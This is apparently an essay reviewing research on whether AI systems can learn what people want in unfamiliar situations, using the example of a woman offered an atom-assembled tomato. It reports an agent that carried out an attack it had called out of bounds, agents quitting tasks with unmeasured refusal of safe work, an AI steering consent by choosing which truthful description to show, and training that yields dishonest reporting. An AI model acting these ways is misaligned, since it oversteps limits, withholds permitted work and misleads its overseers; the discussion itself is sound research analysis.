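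Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They also proved that a small error about a person can have terrible results, but their proof needs a person whose biases affect exactly the actions that the AI happened to observe. They consider this unlikely in practice and add an assumption that excludes it. Roughly, as a want grows stronger, an action that has become less attractive must not become more attractive again. Under this assumption,

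expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the model and the person,

where a larger c means that the assumption holds more strongly. Halving the gap therefore halves the limit on the error. They tested the idea with data from ten people who played a video game about landing a spacecraft. As the model of the players became more realistic, the program made better estimates of where they were trying to land.

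In *Quantifying the Sensitivity*, Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues left open whether their assumption usually holds. They add that two reward functions can assign nearly the same values and still rank everything in opposite order. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation task where the assumption fails.

Even where Hong and colleagues' result holds, it is an average over the situations a person encounters. They acknowledge that they can't put a bound on how badly an AI will perform without knowing where it will be used, because some environments magnify small errors. For instance, an AI that overrates an extra year of life by 0.2 will overrate two hundred years by 40. Someone building a film recommender can reasonably find their result reassuring, but anyone offering a worst-case guarantee has to answer Skalse and Abate's argument.

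### Low error and high regret

Developers usually test a learned reward function on data similar to its training data. Suppose its average squared error on the test data is 0.01. If an option makes up a share p of that data, the error on that option could be as large as √(0.01/p). This is 1 for an option that makes up one example in 100, and 10 for one that makes up one in 10,000. If an option never appears in the test data, the error on it could be any size without changing the test result.

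In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data include every possible action. But they also showed that for any fixed level of error, some realistic distributions of data still allow large regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalise a system for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, as they commonly do in RLHF.

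*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a program that predicts each answer's score with one that predicts the difference between two answers to the same question. Predicting differences cancels anything that raises or lowers all the scores for a question, such as a generous rater, but it can make the estimates noisier. With either method, whether low prediction error leads to low regret still depends on how well the data cover the available actions.

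### Is it enough to agree about disasters?

The breaker now has a strong case that Armstrong's assumption fails outside the familiar range, where the guarantee needs it. A natural reply is that nobody needs a limit on every error, because an AI only has to avoid disasters, not find the best option, and people agree about disasters.

This standard would be much easier to meet. The AI would need one acceptable option and would have to avoid rating any disaster above it. It could confuse good options with excellent ones any number of times and still meet the standard. It could also leave open the questions on which people disagree or haven't settled what they want.

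Ruling out a bad choice generally takes less evidence than predicting the best one, but an observer may still not have enough. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) asks when an observer can be sure that an AI will not make a particular decision in a changed environment, assuming that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the old one. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and new patients also take a drug that alters their blood pressure. The observer can work out only that the AI's preference for one treatment over the other lies between −0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and so cannot rule out either treatment. Ruling one out is easier when the new condition was already common in the old environment. The paper is about predicting AI systems, not inferring what humans want, but anyone who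 tries to rule out disasters using only behaviour faces a similar problem.

Armstrong offers a more hopeful argument. In his example, an AI that knows people want to avoid pain notices that relationships are often painful, so it ends all meaningful human contact. Nearly everyone would call this a disaster. Armstrong argues that if this is clear to us, it will be clear to a very intelligent AI, so even a rough approximation of human preferences should be enough to avoid it.

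Armstrong is probably right that people would agree about this example. Almost everyone wants some company, so we can predict a stranger's answer much as de Font-Reaulx predicted one about the scorpion. But an AI could correctly predict that people would hate to be alone and still isolate them, if its reward function penalised only pain. Armstrong's argument therefore works only if the AI is already trying to follow a good account of what people want, including company.

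Even if it is, the breaker can change the story. The AI first offers people software that filters out hurtful messages, then artificial companions who are never bored or cruel, and then homes where nobody has to deal with neighbours. People accept each offer gladly, and after thirty years hardly anyone speaks to another human being. Some observers would call this a disaster as soon as the companions arrived, while others might not even at the end. About half of De Brigard's students chose to stay in their simulated lives, so we can't assume that everyone would reject artificial company.

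People agree about Armstrong's version partly because he describes the loss in one sentence. An AI's actual plan might have thousands of steps and no such description. People would have to work out where the plan led and then decide whether that was a disaster, and they may disagree about both when the options are radical.

A veto on recognised disasters could still prevent a great deal of harm. In the version of the 10,000 options where the 100 unfamiliar ones are worth 10 points less on average, the AI has a 28 per cent chance of choosing a disaster. If people recognise and veto 99 of the 100 and miss one at random, that chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. But if they miss the one that the AI rates highest, it stays at 28 per cent. The real chance could well lie between these figures, because an AI that learned what people want from human judgments will tend to overrate the same options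 that people do.

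## Can a rule or further reflection carry wants into new territory?

In unfamiliar situations, an AI needs a way to work out what people want without simply copying human judgements. Researchers have proposed extending a person's concepts by rule, calculating new wants from old ones, and predicting what the person would want after learning and thinking more.

We can try each proposal on the same case. Nadia buys only natural food. A company offers her a tomato that a machine assembled atom by atom. No laboratory could distinguish it from a garden tomato, and making it causes no pollution. Does she want it? Many people have firm views about natural food, but none has had to decide this.

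### Replacing a word with what it stood for

In 2019, Armstrong published a plan for turning one person's wants into a single utility function, which works much like a reward function. He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that this route could lead to a safe AI. The plan starts from partial preferences, which are small comparisons that people make in their mental models while holding everything else constant. One example is "I don't want to go down that alley, in case I get mugged." Armstrong acknowledges that treating these comparisons as wants is a normative assumption.

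The AI would find a person's preferences by asking short hypothetical questions, because a long description could steer the answer. Even a short question can create a new preference. The AI would weight each preference by how strongly the person holds it, group similar ones together, extend each group to cover every possible situation, and add up the results. Preferences about preferences, such as wanting to be less biased, could then change the weights.

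Two more rules deal with unfamiliar cases. Answers about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, count for less, however certain the person feels. When a concept stops working, the AI replaces it with qualities people associate with it. Armstrong's example is "natural", which he replaces with "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting" because these are easier to apply in an unfamiliar world.

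Nadia's tomato is healthy and clean but not traditional, so whether she wants it depends on the weights. If health counts for 3, cleanliness for 2 and tradition for 4, the tomato scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and she wants it. If tradition counts for 6, it scores −1, and she doesn't. An AI could learn something about these weights from her everyday choices about foods like bacon, which is traditional but not very healthy. But Nadia may also care that her food once grew. Nearly everything she has ever eaten did, so neither she nor the AI has had any reason to add that to the list.

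The replacement words can fail too. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* points out that someone who wants to be "healthy" might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants their organs to stay as they are would refuse. These two people may want all the same things with today's technology.

Armstrong acknowledges that when data are sparse and unreliable, an AI's starting assumptions tend to dominate its conclusions. Suppose the AI starts with a guess about how much Nadia cares about something and gives it the weight of four of her answers. After 400 answers about ordinary food, the guess makes up 4/404 of the AI's estimate, or about 1 per cent. The AI has only one answer about assembled food, which it counts as a quarter of an answer because the question is so strange. The guess now makes up 4/4.25 of the estimate, or 94 per cent. Discounting an answer that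 may be unreliable is reasonable, but it means that whoever chose the starting guess has largely decided the matter for Nadia.

Even a simple case leaves such choices open. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong imagines a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. When purple cubes arrive, the robot could ignore them, treat them as partly red cubes, or put them in a bin for in-between objects. All three policies fit its earlier preferences. The robot groups a purple 20-sided solid with the cubes, but only because it happens to give more weight to sharp edges than to overall roundness.

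Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and philosophy, raised a harder case. Dai values positive conscious experiences but doesn't know how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. With Nadia's tomato, we know all the relevant physical facts and only her want is in doubt, but we don't know which physical facts matter for conscious experience. Armstrong agreed that standard machine learning can't yet solve this problem. He assigned it to an earlier stage of his plan, where the AI works out what people's mental symbols refer to, but that doesn't solve it.

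Dai thinks people extend concepts like this one by doing philosophy, and that we might teach an AI to do the same if we understood the process better. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith similarly connects philosophy with extending concepts. He adds that an AI would need both the ability and the disposition to extend concepts in ways humans would endorse on reflection.

Another reader argued that once we have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong replied that this is one reason he talks about synthesising a utility function rather than learning one. On this view, the procedure constructs an answer for Nadia rather than finding out whether she already wanted the tomato, and she may not accept that answer. Armstrong expects that when an AI tells people what they really prefer, they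 will almost inevitably say no.

### When a concept comes apart

By 2022, Armstrong was concentrating on how an AI should extend a concept when features that usually occur together no longer do, which he calls concept extrapolation. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he explained that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. Physicists' concept of energy changed with relativity but remained recognisable. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two successors, the quantity physicists define and the feeling of being hot, and "natural" also seems to have more than one.

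His group built a test from pictures of faces. The smiling ones had "happy" written on them and the others had "sad", so an AI could learn to sort them by expression or by text. When it then meets a smiling face marked "sad", it should produce both possible goals as candidates. AI agents often fail to do this. In a simple video game called CoinRun, agents learned to reach a coin that was always at the far right. When someone moved the coin, the agents ignored it and kept going right.

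Armstrong also described an experiment with pictures of two identical digits, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could sort the pictures just as well by the upper left curve of a zero or by hundreds of other fragments. New pictures, even without labels, can show which features can appear without each other. If the program sees many zeros above ones, it has reason to distinguish the top digit from the bottom one. Similarly, an AI that had seen the food assembler at work could discover that food can now be "made of the right molecules" without being "grown from a seed", and could ask Nadia about the difference. This would be useful, though it wouldn't tell the AI her answer.

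When several candidates remain, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, with diminishing returns for each. Suppose one interpretation of Nadia's wants counts only garden food and the other counts only assembled food. If the AI adds the logarithms of the two shares of her diet, half of each scores 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39, while nine tenths of one and a tenth of the other scores −2.41, so it serves her half of each. This would suit someone who values both, but it would work poorly for someone who keeps a strict rule. If a guest might be vegetarian, for example, serving a smaller portion of meat doesn't solve the problem, because any meat would break the guest's rule.

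The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that two interpretations might be exact opposites in a new situation, so no compromise could satisfy both. Armstrong accepted that mixing doesn't really work for directly opposed values, and called his method a placeholder. He would ignore the possibility of a sudden reversal unless something in the person's earlier behaviour suggested one. That is sensible in most cases, since few people would start wanting less money on a particular date, but Nadia's past gives some support to both interpretations.

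Armstrong strongly believes that an AI with a good model of the world could learn from videos of happy people that the goal is happy people, not more videos. He said he hadn't proved this, and that no theory shows that extending human values must succeed or must fail. *Value generalisation 2 the missing hole in AIs abilities* also aims for AI systems to extend values to new situations, but not by training them on transcripts of people reasoning about new moral problems. It says people often recognise an unfamiliar situation without putting their thoughts into words. That is plausible, but the paper withholds some details of its alternative, which makes it hard to assess.

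### Working out new wants from old ones

De Font-Reaulx would begin by asking why Nadia wants natural food. If she wants it for the sake of something else, an AI can work out whether the tomato serves that purpose. His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is the value of the outcome to her in itself, and the sum covers its effects on the other things she cares about. With a little algebra, his simple version of the impact on an outcome x becomes

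Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)].

This multiplies how much x matters to her by how much she thinks o would change its probability. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 10 points to her, and she thinks the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 80 to 90 per cent. Then being vaccinated is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1 point. If she is already immune, being vaccinated is worth nothing.

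De Font-Reaulx argues that standard value learning can go wrong here because a utility function records how much someone values a thing but not why. An AI that saw Miriam get the vaccine might conclude that she likes being vaccinated and miss that she wants to avoid flu.

Suppose avoiding food poisoning is worth 100 points to Nadia, and she believes that switching to assembled food would raise her chance of avoiding it from 97 to 99 per cent. The health benefit of switching is then worth 2 points. If giving up food that grew is in itself worth minus 1 point to her, she should switch, but if it is worth minus 5, she should refuse. That value is part of r(o), which the formula takes as given.

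De Font-Reaulx quotes David Hume's example of where such reasons end. A man exercises to stay healthy and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain. If Nadia's reasons all end in health, the tomato is as easy a case as the scorpion. But if she learned that both kinds of food are equally healthy and still preferred food that grew, the AI would have nothing more basic to infer her preference from.

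The method therefore covers new ways of getting things people already want, which includes many cases, from new vaccines to unprecedented disasters. De Font-Reaulx supports the method with arguments and worked examples, and cites studies suggesting that the brain calculates expected value. Those studies are evidence that many wants depend on other wants, but not that the basic wants extend predictably to new cases.

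He also leaves open what an AI should do about wants that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who thinks smoking is harmless. Nadia would be in a similar position if she avoided assembled food only because she thought it was poisonous.

### What would she want if she knew more?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people we wish we were. He called this our coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's volition is to have box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

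A reply to a blog post about CEV describes how an AI might begin by building a model that predicts a person's decisions. The AI would then separate the person's values from their beliefs, substitute its own more accurate beliefs, and run the model again. If someone was about to drink bleach, thinking it was water, the new run would predict that they choose water instead. It would also predict that Nadia accepts the tomato if her only objection was a false belief about poison. But separating a person's values from their mistakes already requires normative assumptions.

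Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust the result, which he described as provisional.

| Measure | What it describes | How it might apply to Nadia |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated want is | 60 of 100 simulated versions of her accept the tomato and 40 refuse it |
| Muddle | How far the person contradicts herself | She complains if she gets the tomato and complains if she doesn't |
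| Distance | How hard the result would be to explain to her today | She might agree at once, agree only after years of study, or find it incomprehensible |

The AI should act only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree strongly, are predictable and consistent, and meet no strong opposition. A firm wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and inconsistent one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't understand, Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a newly built AI should ask a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

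Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, still has the AI act only on wants that most people would share after extrapolation. Nearly everyone might want not to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The assembled tomato is probably more like a pizza topping, so the AI would neither force it on Nadia nor ban it. This seems right for a tomato, but it leaves open what she wants.

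People may also agree less the further their wants are extrapolated. *CEV*, a short essay, imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian, whose beliefs tell us little about how they treat their neighbours, more about how they vote, and a great deal about how they would redesign the universe. The essay suggests finding what people agree on first, then extrapolating. One reader replied that social pressure makes people behave alike much faster than it makes them value the same things. If so, some of the disagreement that appears after extrapolation would have existed all along. Either way, finding agreement first doesn't guarantee that it will survive extrapolation.

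### Too many ideal advisers

Philosophers have proposed similar theories, called ideal adviser theories, in which what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would advise. The theories are based on the ideal version's advice rather than its own wants because the person and the ideal version may need different things. For example, a man going to the cinema has reason to check when the film starts, but a fully informed version of him would have no reason to check because he would already know.

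Crazy88 and a co-author examined whether four objections that the philosopher David Sobel raised in 1994 also apply to CEV. One objection is that there are too many ideal advisers. An ideal version of Nadia at 30 may disagree with an ideal version of her at 60, and it seems arbitrary to listen to only one.

Two more objections depend on the assumption, which L. A. Paul shares, that people can judge some lives only by living them. Living one life may also make it impossible to judge another fairly. So the ideal Nadia might have to live on garden food, forget it, live on assembled food, and then recover both sets of memories. But remembering a life alongside many others may be too unlike living it for her to judge it properly, or the process might drive her mad. Sobel's last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might think the real Nadia's life so limited that she would be better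 off dead.

Crazy88 and the co-author suggest replacing the single adviser with a kind of parliament. The AI would simulate versions of Nadia that had developed from different starting times and along different paths, and they would vote and make trades. Nobody would need to live several lives in turn, and the votes and trades would combine the members' views. This avoids all but the last of Sobel's objections. However, no member would have lived every life, and the result would depend on which versions were included. A parliament of Nadias who had grown up on farms might reject the tomato, while one of astronaut Nadias might accept it.

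They also point out that CEV only has to give an AI a good enough estimate of what is good for someone, whereas ideal adviser theories define it. This makes small imperfections in the parliament less worrying, but it doesn't help if different reasonable ways of choosing the members give opposite answers.

Nadia could choose which versions of herself to trust. She may know, for example, that she makes better decisions after a good night's sleep. But if she has to choose between an adviser who loves gardening and one who loves new technology, she faces much the same question about the tomato as before.

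### When a person's own values fail

All of these procedures ask people questions or model their judgements. Dai argues that human values may make sense only within a small, poorly defined region of possible situations, and produce essentially random answers outside it. He compares this to machine learning systems, which also fail in situations far from their experience. For example, people can design inputs, called adversarial examples, that make an image classifier produce absurd outputs.

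An AI could then cause harm while trying to help. Suppose it assembles a million foods and looks for the one Nadia likes most. It might find a recipe that sets off her sense of home and childhood more strongly than any real meal has. She would say she loved it, and an AI that predicted her reaction perfectly would detect no error. The overestimate could be Nadia's own here, rather than the AI's as in the example of 10,000 options. Dai similarly worries that an AI might produce an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

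One reader asked how someone's values could be wrong by their own standards. This reader expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to rank them at random. Dai replied that values apply to our mental models of the world, and that if a situation is alien enough, we can't build a model of it to evaluate. Another researcher thought people were less fragile than image classifiers, because they can reason explicitly and notice when something is strange. Explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very unlike those in which they evolved. This is a good reply for many cases, but it doesn't cover Nadia's favourite recipe, because the recipe wouldn't feel strange to her.

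Another participant thought that reflection leads people astray and instinct protects them. A grand theory may persuade someone that killing a whole class of people will bring about a golden age, while their gut feeling is that killing so many people is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings also come from a narrow range of experience. For example, a computer game might accidentally evolve creatures that seem conscious. Instinct gives little guidance on whether someone may switch the game off after saving it, or whether it matters if they never intend to restart it or an identical copy is running elsewhere. Leaving every copy running for ever could waste a great deal.

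Dai later suggested using instinct and reasoning to check each other. If Nadia feels disgusted by the tomato but can find no reason to refuse it, she has good grounds to wait and think. She can't tell from the disagreement which of the two is mistaken, because disgust protects people from rotten food but also puts them off harmless things. Instinct and reasoning can also share the same error, as when people reason their way to what they already wanted to believe.

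Dai also proposed relying on simulated people in a safe and familiar environment, where nobody could manipulate them and nothing would change too fast. A critic doubted that they could judge new experiences while so far removed from them. Another participant replied that they could choose to have those experiences when they felt ready. Nadia could then approach the tomato gradually, but she might still reach different conclusions depending on what she tried first.

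### Would different starting points lead to the same place?

Reflection would be safer if people who began with somewhat distorted values tended to correct them. AI researchers call the range of starting points that lead to the same result a basin of attraction. Christiano used the idea to argue for AI that accepts correction. He reasoned that even if such an AI only roughly understood what its overseer wanted, it would know that the overseer wanted it to understand better, and would try to improve.

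In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai asks whether the overseer's own values would improve in the same way. People may give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against it, or try new experiences without enough caution. An AI that faithfully served such people might preserve those faults.

One commenter guessed that the basin was broad in some directions and very narrow in others, and thought careful reflection could correct itself if it removed mistakes faster than it introduced them. Suppose each round of reflection removes a fifth of a person's mistakes and adds one new mistake. Whether they begin with 100 mistakes or 10, the number settles at five, because each round then removes one mistake and adds one. But this works only if the person can recognise mistakes. A cult member who has learned to regard doubt as a mistake will use each round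 to remove more doubts.

*Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* claims more confidently that value learning converges on human values if it starts close enough. *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* extends this claim to quite crude starting points, as long as they contain a minimum of information. This is encouraging if the AI mainly has to correct its own errors about a want that people already have. But an AI can converge on Nadia's answer only if she already has one, or if any reasonable way of reflecting would lead her to the same one.

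Reflection might not lead her to a single answer. She might come to see her old attachment to soil as superstition after living on assembled food for ten years, or come to see food from a machine as a loss if she spent those years gardening instead. Each version of her could know all the facts, think carefully, and approve of how she reached her view, and more reflection might only make each of them surer.

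Another commenter on Dai's essay expected a long process of mutual influence between people and AI to have several such end points. To choose between them, the commenter proposed that the AI prefer paths that leave people able to survive as hunter-gatherers and rebuild civilisation if it collapsed. This would rule out a future in which everyone sat with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre. It would also favour Nadia the gardener, who could still feed herself if the machines stopped. The test makes sense as insurance against disaster, but choosing it is a normative assumption, and the Nadia who likes assembled food might reject it.

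## Can an AI act well without knowing what people want in unfamiliar cases?

An AI could do Nadia's shopping without working out whether she wants the assembled tomato. It could keep buying the garden tomatoes she has always eaten. It could ask her, and meanwhile avoid doing anything that would take the choice away. Or it could look after her while she learns more, and let her decide once she is better informed. If any of these works in general, an AI could do without much of the knowledge that the breaker has shown to be missing.

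### Holding back

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) showed how a robot could avoid something nobody had warned it about. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She gives it points for arriving and makes dirt paths worth more than grass, but she doesn't think about lava. A robot that took her numbers literally could drive into lava.

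The researchers' robot instead treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants, and only in the kind of place she was thinking of when she wrote it. Their model assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to good behaviour there:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V is how well the robot would do by Alice's true standards if it followed her stated reward in the environment she had in mind, and β reflects how good she is at writing reward functions. That environment contains no lava, so V is the same whether she hates lava or loves it. Her stated reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about her feelings toward lava as it was before.

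Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose a short route across lava is worth 5 points plus whatever lava is worth to Alice, and a long way round is worth 3. If lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the short route scores −5, 5 or 15. The average is 5, so a robot that maximises the average score still takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot compare worst cases, which favours the long way round. In simulated landscapes where about 5 per cent of the ground was lava, their robot entered lava less often than a robot that took its stated reward literally.

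The drawback is that the robot would take the long way round even if the strange ground were worth 10 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason.

Comparing worst cases also requires a reference point, because rewards have no natural zero. If the designers give one of two options a value of zero under every candidate reward function, the robot picks that option unless the other is better under all of them. With Nadia's usual food as the reference, an AI would refuse assembled food if it were worse under any plausible account of her wants. If she had grown up on assembled food, the AI would refuse the garden tomato instead. For someone with a fatal illness, there may be no safe reference point, since doing nothing also has a terrible worst case.

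### Unfamiliar cases that look ordinary

The robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it gave lava one of those three labels, sometimes "target". An AI can't be cautious about an unfamiliar option if it has mistaken that option for a familiar one.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut centres a research agenda on this problem. He argues that no training can cover everything an AI will meet, and that the right answer in a new situation may not follow from the training. For example, a robot that has only made coffee on a clear counter has no evidence about whether it may break a vase. People also can't check every action of every AI. Plaut therefore wants an AI to recognise unfamiliar situations itself, and then ask for help or do something safe.

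Plaut's team tested this on CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run to the right instead of to the coin. The agent could hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and the team compared ways of deciding when it should. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs did no better than handing over randomly chosen levels from the start. One of the two best methods simply had the agent ask for help with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer it was stuck in a level, the more likely it was to get help. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wrong place is harmless in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late.

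An earlier version of the experiment, reported in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), suggests why detection is so hard. Methods based on the agent's internal state asked for help only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin. The agent had never needed to keep track of the coin separately from the wall, so its internal state showed nothing unusual when someone moved the coin. An AI that had never represented the fact that Nadia's food once grew would have the same difficulty with the assembled tomato, whose taste and chemistry are ordinary.

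Language models can recognise some risky situations when told to look for them. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and hidden risks. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to give Alice Smith delivery access, and the agent has to notice that it might choose the wrong person. The researchers then told the agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3.

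| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Across all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Just mentioning that quitting was possible raised safety by 0.17. These models are now old, but GPT-5 was almost as safe as Claude 4 Sonnet while quitting far less, so better judgement can let a model stay safe without quitting as often.

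The real loss of helpfulness is probably larger than the experiment suggests. Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon 72 per cent of its tasks with almost no loss of helpfulness because it had been doing them badly anyway. The experiment also used only tasks with hidden risks, so we don't know how much safe work the models would have refused. Plaut adds that simply reminding the models to be careful might have had much of the same effect. An agent may also recognise a limit and still break it, as Mythos 5 did when it answered that an attack was out of bounds and carried it out anyway.

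Plaut and his co-authors have also proved that caution can work under certain assumptions. In one result, an agent asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too unlike anything it has seen. Over time, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks both shrink towards zero, even if some mistakes are permanent. In a 2026 result, the agent has no mentor and can either act or choose a safe fallback worth 0. This proof assumes that the value of acting doesn't change too suddenly as situations become less familiar. Suppose an ordinary meal is worth 1 to Nadia and the value can fall by at most 0.5 for each unit of unfamiliarity. Any meal within two units is then worth at least 0, so the AI can safely let her try it.

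Both results require an accurate measure of how different two situations are. Laboratory tests would show no difference between the assembled tomato and a garden one, but for someone who cares how her food was produced, the assembled tomato may be less like a garden tomato than anything she has ever eaten. Value can also drop suddenly, as it does for the vegetarian guest when a meal contains even a little meat. Finally, an agent that does nearly as well as its mentor is limited by how good the mentor's own choices are, and Nadia, the mentor in this case, is still undecided.

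### Asking people and keeping their options open

An AI could still help Nadia make up her mind. A reply in *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, a forum discussion of the Alignment Research Center's plans, describes a good outcome as one where AI gives people the time and safety to work out what they want and preserves their options meanwhile. It also says people should choose when and how AI takes part in their moral thinking, rather than leaving this to competition. A reader of Christiano's essay on goal inference similarly suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, an AI should protect their ability to act for themselves, even if this predictably satisfies fewer of their preferences.

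This requires much less human agreement. People who disagree about the ideal life nearly all want to stay alive, know what is going on, and be able to change their minds, much as they agree about health and wealth. An AI could often act well by respecting wants like these, without taking a position on permanent bliss.

But it's less clear what being able to change course means when the options are strange. Suppose a machine for permanent bliss has an off switch. Anyone can leave at any time, but nobody does, because nobody inside wants to. One person would say that the users can still change course, while another would say that they lost that ability when they went in. Both want people to be able to change course, but past cases don't settle who is right, because people who could leave a bad situation usually wanted to.

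Keeping or adding some options can also mean losing others. A dying man who puts off a treatment that would erase his memories keeps them for now, but he will soon die and have no options. If a thousand kinds of assembled food appear in the shops and the last farm closes, Nadia has more to choose from but has lost the one thing she may have wanted. An AI can't preserve every option, so it has to know which ones matter, and that depends partly on what people want. People sometimes want to close options too, as when a gambler asks to be barred from a casino.

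Keeping someone informed is hard when the AI understands the choice far better than they do. Suppose a full account of a treatment would take 10,000 pages, and a woman is willing to read only one. One page could truthfully say "You would keep nearly all your memories" and another "You would not recognise your daughter". She might accept the treatment after reading the first and refuse it after reading the second. If the AI can predict her reaction to every honest page, it decides whether she accepts by choosing which page to show her.

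A careful AI could describe the treatment to her in several ways and act only if her answer stayed the same. This would be a good rule for large and permanent choices, but it wouldn't tell the AI what to do when her answer changed. If 60 out of 100 honest descriptions led her to accept and 40 led her to refuse, picking a description at random would be even-handed, but it would amount to a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of treatment.

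People would also need to trust what the AI told them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on an AI's behaviour can't guarantee this. In one example, developers use an engineer's verdicts to train an AI to judge whether computer code is correct. The AI could learn to report whether the code works, or to predict what the engineer would say. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes in training, both policies receive the same reward. They give different answers later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

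The result is worse if the engineer makes mistakes in training and the AI can learn their pattern, because every AI that performs as well as possible will then predict the engineer. People who rate answers about radical new treatments will surely make such mistakes.

The theorem shows only that such training may produce a dishonest AI. It also applies only to training that selects AIs by performance alone, so a method that favours honesty by examining an AI's internal workings might avoid the problem. The theorem concerns questions of fact, such as whether the woman would recognise her daughter. It assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that the question clearly refers to one of them, but "Would I want this?" may not refer to anything that already has a value.

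### Letting later selves decide

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to define a good goal for an AI without specifying what is good. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for defining a goal as whatever a given process would work out. Coherent extrapolated volition is another example. In Christiano's version, the process is a very long period of human deliberation. He believed this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to something terrible if an AI pursued it without restriction, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

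Christiano and colleagues sketched a more practical version in the 2021 report that introduced the guarded diamond. They assume that researchers can make an AI answer ordinary factual questions honestly. The AI then considers several ways Nadia's next day could go. Rather than judging a universe full of bliss, Nadia only compares the people she might be in 24 hours, perhaps one who has eaten and slept well and another who has missed a meal, and picks the one she would rather trust with the next decision. That future Nadia chooses a successor in the same way, or hands the choice to somebody wiser. After many such steps, the last person in the chain has had time to understand questions that make no sense to Nadia today, and the AI chooses its actions by predicting what that person would think of them.

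The AI doesn't have to predict those distant opinions in detail, only that future people would not want to be dead or powerless. So it keeps people safe, gathers resources and influence on their behalf, and waits for them to decide how to use both.

The proposal breaks a judgement that nobody can make into a chain of thousands, each meant to be familiar enough that almost anybody can make it. People already decide whether to take a course or spend time with a new group of friends, knowing that it will change them a little, and they usually have a fair idea of whether they trust the person they will be the next morning.

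But small steps can add up. Suppose Nadia's values shift by a tenth of a unit each day, too little for her to notice. If the shifts go in random directions, she will typically have moved about 10 units after 10,000 days, or 27 years (0.1 × √10,000). If they all go the same way, she will have moved 1,000 units. She can't correct the shift by looking back, because she would be judging it by values that have already shifted.

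Christiano and colleagues recognise this risk and compare the process to a bucket brigade. They reply that people in ordinary life also make choices that affect who they become, and that their proposal lets people be as cautious as they would be without AI. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects perfection, but in ordinary life nothing searches thousands of possible tomorrows every day for the one that today's Nadia likes best. If her judgement has even a slight weakness, such as a bias towards flattering versions of herself, the search will find it repeatedly.

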